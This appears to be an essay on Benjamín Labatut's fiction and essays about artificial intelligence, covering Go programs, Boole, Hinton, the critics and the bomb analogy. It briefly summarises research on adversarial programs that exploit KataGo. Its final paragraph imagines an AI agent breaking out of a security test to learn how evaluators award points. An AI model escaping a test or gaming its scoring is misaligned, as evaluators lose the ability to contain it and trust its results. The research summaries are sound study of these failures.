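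In July 2026 Shin Jinseo beat KataGo, the leading open-source program, by two games to one. The result was remarkable, but Shin was allowed to place two stones before KataGo's first move, an advantage of about eighteen points. According to now 財經's *AI大戰* (2026), he had a 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the last game, and he had five hours to think while KataGo had to move within twenty seconds. Lantz calls the handicap slight, but Morse says another strong program wins about 90 per cent of its casual games against professionals even when it gives them the same handicap. In the second game Shin played a long corner sequence perfectly because he had learned the answers from KataGo and memorised them.

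KataGo has also lost to a program trained purely to exploit it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until too late. Human amateurs could beat the program, and one amateur learned its trick and used it successfully. In a 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

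Morse told Lantz that further training has since fixed the obvious versions of the trick, though he expects other weaknesses to exist. His account concerns a newer version of KataGo but is less rigorous than the 2024 experiments. Either way, a program can be far stronger than any human and still make a blunder that a club player would avoid. Labatut's picture of a tireless, near-divine opponent does not allow for this kind of failure.

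### The critics and the later record

Rothfeld called the Go chapter the "most extraordinary segment" of the book. Garrett Biggs thought it the weakest. In *The Unruly Limits of Materialism in “The MANIAC”* (2023), published in the Chicago Review of Books, he wrote that it "falls flat" after the first two parts and that the novel sounds like "a stale thinkpiece" when the narrator calls AI "a future that inspires hope and horror". He also warned that AlphaGo might one day look like a "souped-up cousin" of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but added that "we just don't know yet".

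The comparison was already weak in 2023. Both machines searched ahead, but Deep Blue's engineers built its judgement of positions largely by hand, whereas AlphaGo learned its own and AlphaZero applied the method to other games. Biggs had better reason to ask whether any of this would lead beyond games. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says move 37 was a sign that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. He is not a neutral source, but DeepMind did go on to build AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

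Mathematics is closer to Go than most human activities are, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and, together with a geometry program, reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

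AlphaFold and these proofs settle Biggs's doubt about whether machine intelligence would amount to more than winning at games. But not every later advance came from AlphaGo. Claude is a language model that learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Alpöge guided its approach until, in words that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That is very different from AlphaZero, which taught itself alone. Biggs's complaint about the prose also stands, because "hope and horror" was already a tired phrase in 2023 and accurate predictions wouldn't change that.

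## Labatut's essay and interviews on artificial intelligence (2023 to 2026)

Labatut wrote about AI in his own voice, rather than through characters, in *The Gods of Logic*, an essay in the July 2024 issue of Harper's Magazine. It is his fullest account of his views on the subject and his last known statement about it.

### From Dune to Geoffrey Hinton

The essay opens with the Butlerian Jihad, a war in the fictional history behind Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. Humans rise up against the thinking machines that have almost enslaved them and, after nearly a century of slaughter, outlaw the machines. Labatut stresses that the rebels were also fighting a machinelike attitude in themselves. According to one saying he quotes, men handed their thinking over to machines, and this let "other men with machines" enslave them.

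He then turns to ancient India and the Altar of Fire described in the Vedas, relying on the Italian writer Roberto Calasso. In the myth, the god Prajapati tells his children that they can escape Death by building an altar in the shape of a bird. It needs 10,800 bricks, one for each hour of the Vedic year (360 days of thirty "hours"), plus border stones and further bricks. The gods became immortal this way, but Death denied humans the same escape. Labatut writes that the people who went on building such altars must have looked, from a distance, like "bricklayers gone mad", and he sees the same folly in those who build AI. He draws this as an analogy and doesn't claim that the altar influenced anybody who designed a computer.

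With George Boole (1815–1864) the essay becomes history. Boole was a largely self-taught English mathematician who, after a mystical experience in a field, believed he would uncover the rules of human thought. In his algebra, a symbol such as x picks out a class of things. Picking out the same class twice changes nothing, so

x² = x, or x(1 − x) = 0

The only ordinary numbers that satisfy this are 0 and 1, which can stand for false and true.

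Boole used his logic on God as well. Labatut quotes a handwritten note with four premises:

- God is omnipotent if and only if everything happens according to his will.
- If God is perfectly good and everything happens according to his will, absolute evil does not exist.
- If God is omnipotent and purely benevolent, pain either does not exist or exists only as an instrument of good.
- Pain exists.

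According to Labatut, Boole's system made it "categorically true" that absolute evil does not exist and that pain serves good. The premises prove less than that. Let O mean that God is omnipotent, G that he is perfectly good, E that absolute evil exists, and I that pain exists only as an instrument of good. Then all that follows is

(O ∧ G) → (¬E ∧ I)

In words, if God is omnipotent and good, there is no absolute evil and pain serves good. The note doesn't establish that God is omnipotent and good, which a devout man would have taken for granted. Labatut misses a chance here, because the note illustrates the limits of logic better than most of the breakdowns in his books.

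Labatut then turns to Claude Shannon, who realised as a graduate student at MIT that electrical switches obey Boole's algebra. Current gets through two switches in a row only if both are closed (AND), and through two switches side by side if at least one is closed (OR), so an engineer can design a circuit by doing algebra. Labatut says the world ignored Boole for more than eighty years after his death, until Shannon chanced upon his book. But Shannon submitted his thesis in 1937, seventy-three years after Boole died, and logicians such as William Stanley Jevons, Charles Sanders Peirce and Ernst Schröder had developed the algebra in between. By leaving them out, Labatut credits two lone geniuses with the work of a tradition, the habit that Steingart criticised in *The MANIAC*.

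In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first mathematical model of a neuron. It receives signals x<sub>i</sub>, each 0 or 1, and fires if

Σ x<sub>i</sub> ≥ θ

where θ is a threshold. With two inputs, a threshold of 2 gives AND and a threshold of 1 gives OR. A further kind of input, which blocks firing, gives NOT. A network of these units can therefore perform any operation in Boole's logic. Labatut acknowledges that the model was too simple to describe a real brain. He also follows Pitts to an alcoholic's death in a boarding house, which fits the pattern of his books.

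The last figure is Geoffrey Hinton, Boole's great-great-grandson. In the 1980s Hinton championed networks that learn by changing the strength of their connections. Most researchers then thought a machine would have to reason by applying logical rules to symbols. Hinton answered that crows solve puzzles without language. His approach became successful after 2010, when there was enough data and computing power, and in spring 2023 he left Google to warn people about the result.

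The line from Boole breaks here, as Labatut partly admits when he notes that Boole believed what Hinton rejected. Computer chips run on Boole's logic, but Labatut points out that vacuum cleaners do too. A neural network's behavior depends mainly on the weights it has learned, which nobody wrote down as rules. "God of Logic" is therefore a poor name for a system like ChatGPT. The Marginalian's *The Mind in the Machine* (2023) quotes the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who complained thirty years before ChatGPT that people from Boole to the AI pioneers had imagined an intelligence based on pure logic, without "anything so messy as 'meaning'". His objection to the symbol-manipulators is fair, but it applies much less to a model that learned from human writing.

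### What the essay argues and recommends

The essay's only real argument that AI threatens human survival is Hinton's. Hinton argues that a person's knowledge dies with them, whereas anyone can store a network's weights and run them again on other hardware. "So, we've got immortality," he said. "But it's not for us." Such a system can absorb everything people have written and might then learn directly from the world, much faster than we do. He concluded that humanity may be "a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". But durability and speed don't show that a system would displace people, and Labatut doesn't explain why it would.

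Labatut wonders whether "some unconscious part" of Hinton, who doesn't believe in God, whispered that God had chosen him to find the mechanisms of thought. Hinton kneels at meals because of a bad back, and Labatut compares him to a monk at an altar. By posing the idea as a question, Labatut can suggest a motive without offering evidence for it. Still, readers can tell that he is speculating, which is often impossible in his books. He also warns that one story about Boole's death may be apocryphal.

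Labatut's forecast is milder than his imagery. He thinks superintelligent AI is "perhaps even impossible", and less likely than upheaval in society, culture and the economy. He also mentions the suspicion that AI companies encourage the horror story about superintelligence to attract investment.

Labatut's clearest recommendation is that people should do all they can to stop AI from giving more power to the few who can build it. He says we can still decide the limits on AI, but he doesn't propose any or say who should enforce them. He also asks readers to "consider" Herbert's commandment against making a machine in the likeness of a human mind. It is unclear what this would forbid, because he has just said that AI is neither alive nor conscious and lacks the contradictory nature of our minds.

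Finally, Labatut recommends fiction, particularly *Dune*, as a way of exploring the future. He admires Herbert's "Golden Path", in which humanity escapes tyranny and extinction by becoming more diverse and less predictable. He leaves out that in the novels the Golden Path is the plan of an emperor who rules as a tyrant for some 3,500 years. Herbert's people have also outlawed thinking machines but are still not free, living in a feudal empire whose nobles employ specially trained humans as computers.

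### What he told interviewers

Most of Labatut's other remarks about AI come from the publicity for *The MANIAC*. On 7 August 2023 he told Publishers Weekly it was "terrible" that AI was being born just as the book came out. He thought announcing something that may never happen was better because it is more mysterious. He was speaking as a novelist who regretted the timing, so the remark is little evidence of whether he thought AI dangerous.

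He sounded more alarmed in The Telegraph on 27 August, when he told Claire Allfree that anyone not having panic attacks about AI and climate change hadn't been paying attention. But he had also told Publishers Weekly that he hoped readers of his books would "be turned on and have a panic attack at the same time". In the Harper's essay, a year later, he instead treats panic as an obstacle to thinking.

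Dalva's undated profile for Literary Hub belongs to the same period. Labatut told him, "when we look down at our phones, it's prayer." He went through a short period of "intense, all-consuming faith" as a young man, so he is not using religious words casually. Speaking of interviews in general rather than AI, he also said he gets "huffy" about them because "I don't have definite views."

In NPR's *Benjamín Labatut's novel 'The Maniac' follows an AI scientist* (7 October 2023), Labatut described the future as a mist that nobody can see beyond. When the host took comfort in the thought that AI could not have written the novel, Labatut answered, "For now." He added that we don't know what AI can do or what we can do with it.

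In Barcelona in November, he said that his books are not denunciations, according to an agency report of 16 November, El Llanquihue's *Labatut* (2023). He expected some people to treat AI systems as gods, crediting them with attributes they don't have, and others to condemn them like fundamentalists. He said sensible people would need to know when to adopt each attitude. He also described the narrator of the Go chapters as dry, as if the AI were telling its own story, which suggests that he meant those chapters to be cold.

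In an undated interview for Lampoon magazine, Labatut told Nowakowski that there is a "new god in the world" called the computer. Yet he expected AI to inherit our prejudices and delirium, because there is "no reason without tinges of madness". When Nowakowski admitted to fearing the future, he told her to forget about it and remember that people had survived the horrors of the recent past.

These statements share little except the claim that nobody can see what is coming. Coverage of Labatut's work since the *Harper's* essay has been retrospective. In November 2026, *Primeros abismos de Labatut* (Pose, 2026) reviewed a new edition of his first stories.

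### Critics who read a warning

Reviewers have often taken the books as warnings anyway. Nautilus' *The Creeping Techno-Horror of “The MANIAC”* (2023) says that Labatut shows history repeating itself, first with the atomic bomb and now with AI. It opens with Labatut's Feynman saying of the bombs that "It was as if those awful things had a will of their own". The reviewer could find no evidence that Feynman said this, but thinks its truth "is not what matters". The parallel rests on history, though, so it matters that the line is Labatut's. It shows how the bomb looks to a novelist worried about AI, rather than how it felt to one of the people who built it.

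Another line in the review has better support. Labatut's von Neumann says that "what we are creating now is a monster" whose influence will change history, provided any history is left. George Dyson's history *Turing's Cathedral* quotes nearly the same words from a memoir by von Neumann's wife Klára, so Labatut did not invent them, although they are second-hand.

In *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider* (Issues in Science and Technology, summer 2024), Trapani warns that judging the past by present concerns can ruin fiction, but admits that he can't help reading *The MANIAC* through today's AI. The book encourages this reading, since one narrator attributes "a sinister, machinelike intelligence" to von Neumann, whose silence makes his mind seem as closed as a computer. Trapani adds that AI has so far increased chaos rather than reduced it.

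He also mistakenly quotes von Neumann's 1955 essay as saying that technology is part of us "just like the web is part of the spider", and takes his title from the line, which Labatut made up. Franklin feared this kind of mistake in 2021, and here a former editor of a science policy journal made it.

Augusto Varas, in El Mostrador's *La singularidad de Benjamín Labatut* (2026), sees Labatut more broadly as one of those who try to make sense of the world by examining the spirit of their age. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books is colder, likening the Faustian bargain in Labatut's stories to a conservation law. If Labatut applies that law to every discovery, we can't use it to judge whether AI is more dangerous than fertiliser.

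### Machines as gods

Religious language does explain some of the history. Boole thought he was approaching the mind of God, and he wasn't the first. Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation* describes a medallion that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz designed in 1697 to celebrate binary notation, with an image of the creation beside a table of binary numbers. A purely technical history would leave out why these men cared so much. But their motives aren't evidence of how the machines behave.

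It can also describe how people treat AI. Labatut's prediction that some people would worship AI and others condemn it is sensible and testable. The comparison of phones with prayer is looser, because someone praying usually believes that someone is listening, and a person checking the weather does not. Asking a chatbot for guidance at night comes closer to prayer.

Labatut's language is least useful for describing the AI systems themselves. He told Nowakowski that he treats mathematics as a "lost realm of gods, goddesses, and spirits", but also that he doesn't understand it and has "no gift for it at all". Some of the darkness he finds in mathematics may come from his not understanding it.

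A better case for mystery starts with the sociologist Max Weber, who argued in 1917 that modern people live in a disenchanted world. He meant that they believe they could find out how their machines work, even though few tram passengers, for example, know how a tram works. Western Sydney University's *Nuclear bombs, AI and the madness of reason* presents *The MANIAC* as evidence against Weber, because the science behind bombs and AI grew out of abstract speculation and was never merely practical. Neural networks challenge his claim more directly, since even the engineers who build one often can't say why its weights produce a particular answer. Labatut's gods convey how strange that is, but researchers who study the inside of these networks describe the same ignorance more precisely and treat it as a problem to work on.

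Calling AI a god also undermines Labatut's best recommendation, which is to limit the power of the people who own and build AI, because a god has no owners.

### Does the bomb analogy hold?

Labatut is ambivalent about the bomb. He told Nowakowski that he brings atomic power into the book because computation is a greater power than splitting atoms. In the Harper's essay, he says the feared AI apocalypse differs from nuclear war because it arises from things we have always valued, such as reason and intelligence. The contrast is weaker than he thinks, since the bomb also came out of reason, as his fictionalized Grothendieck complains.

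The analogy is strongest when it compares the people involved. In both cases, scientists pressed on because they could, rivals gave them a reason to hurry, and some were horrified afterwards. Early computers and the hydrogen bomb also share a history.

The comparison works less well for the technologies. Los Alamos physicists could estimate what their bomb would do before they exploded one, while ChatGPT did things that Hinton had thought were decades away. In this respect, AI is a better example than the bomb of Labatut's theme of power without understanding. The two also differ in how governments can control them. A government that wants a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for, but anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them. Training the strongest models still takes enormous numbers of chips, which governments can count. But people use AI for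 ordinary work every day, which makes a ban much harder to accept than a ban on warheads.

The line Labatut invented for Feynman suits AI better than it suits the bomb. An AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, can take steps that nobody chose for it, while a bomb has no will and does nothing until somebody uses it. Suppose an agent broke out of a security test to find out how the evaluators award points. Its developers would have failed to contain it, much as Labatut fears, but the agent would only have been trying to get a good score.
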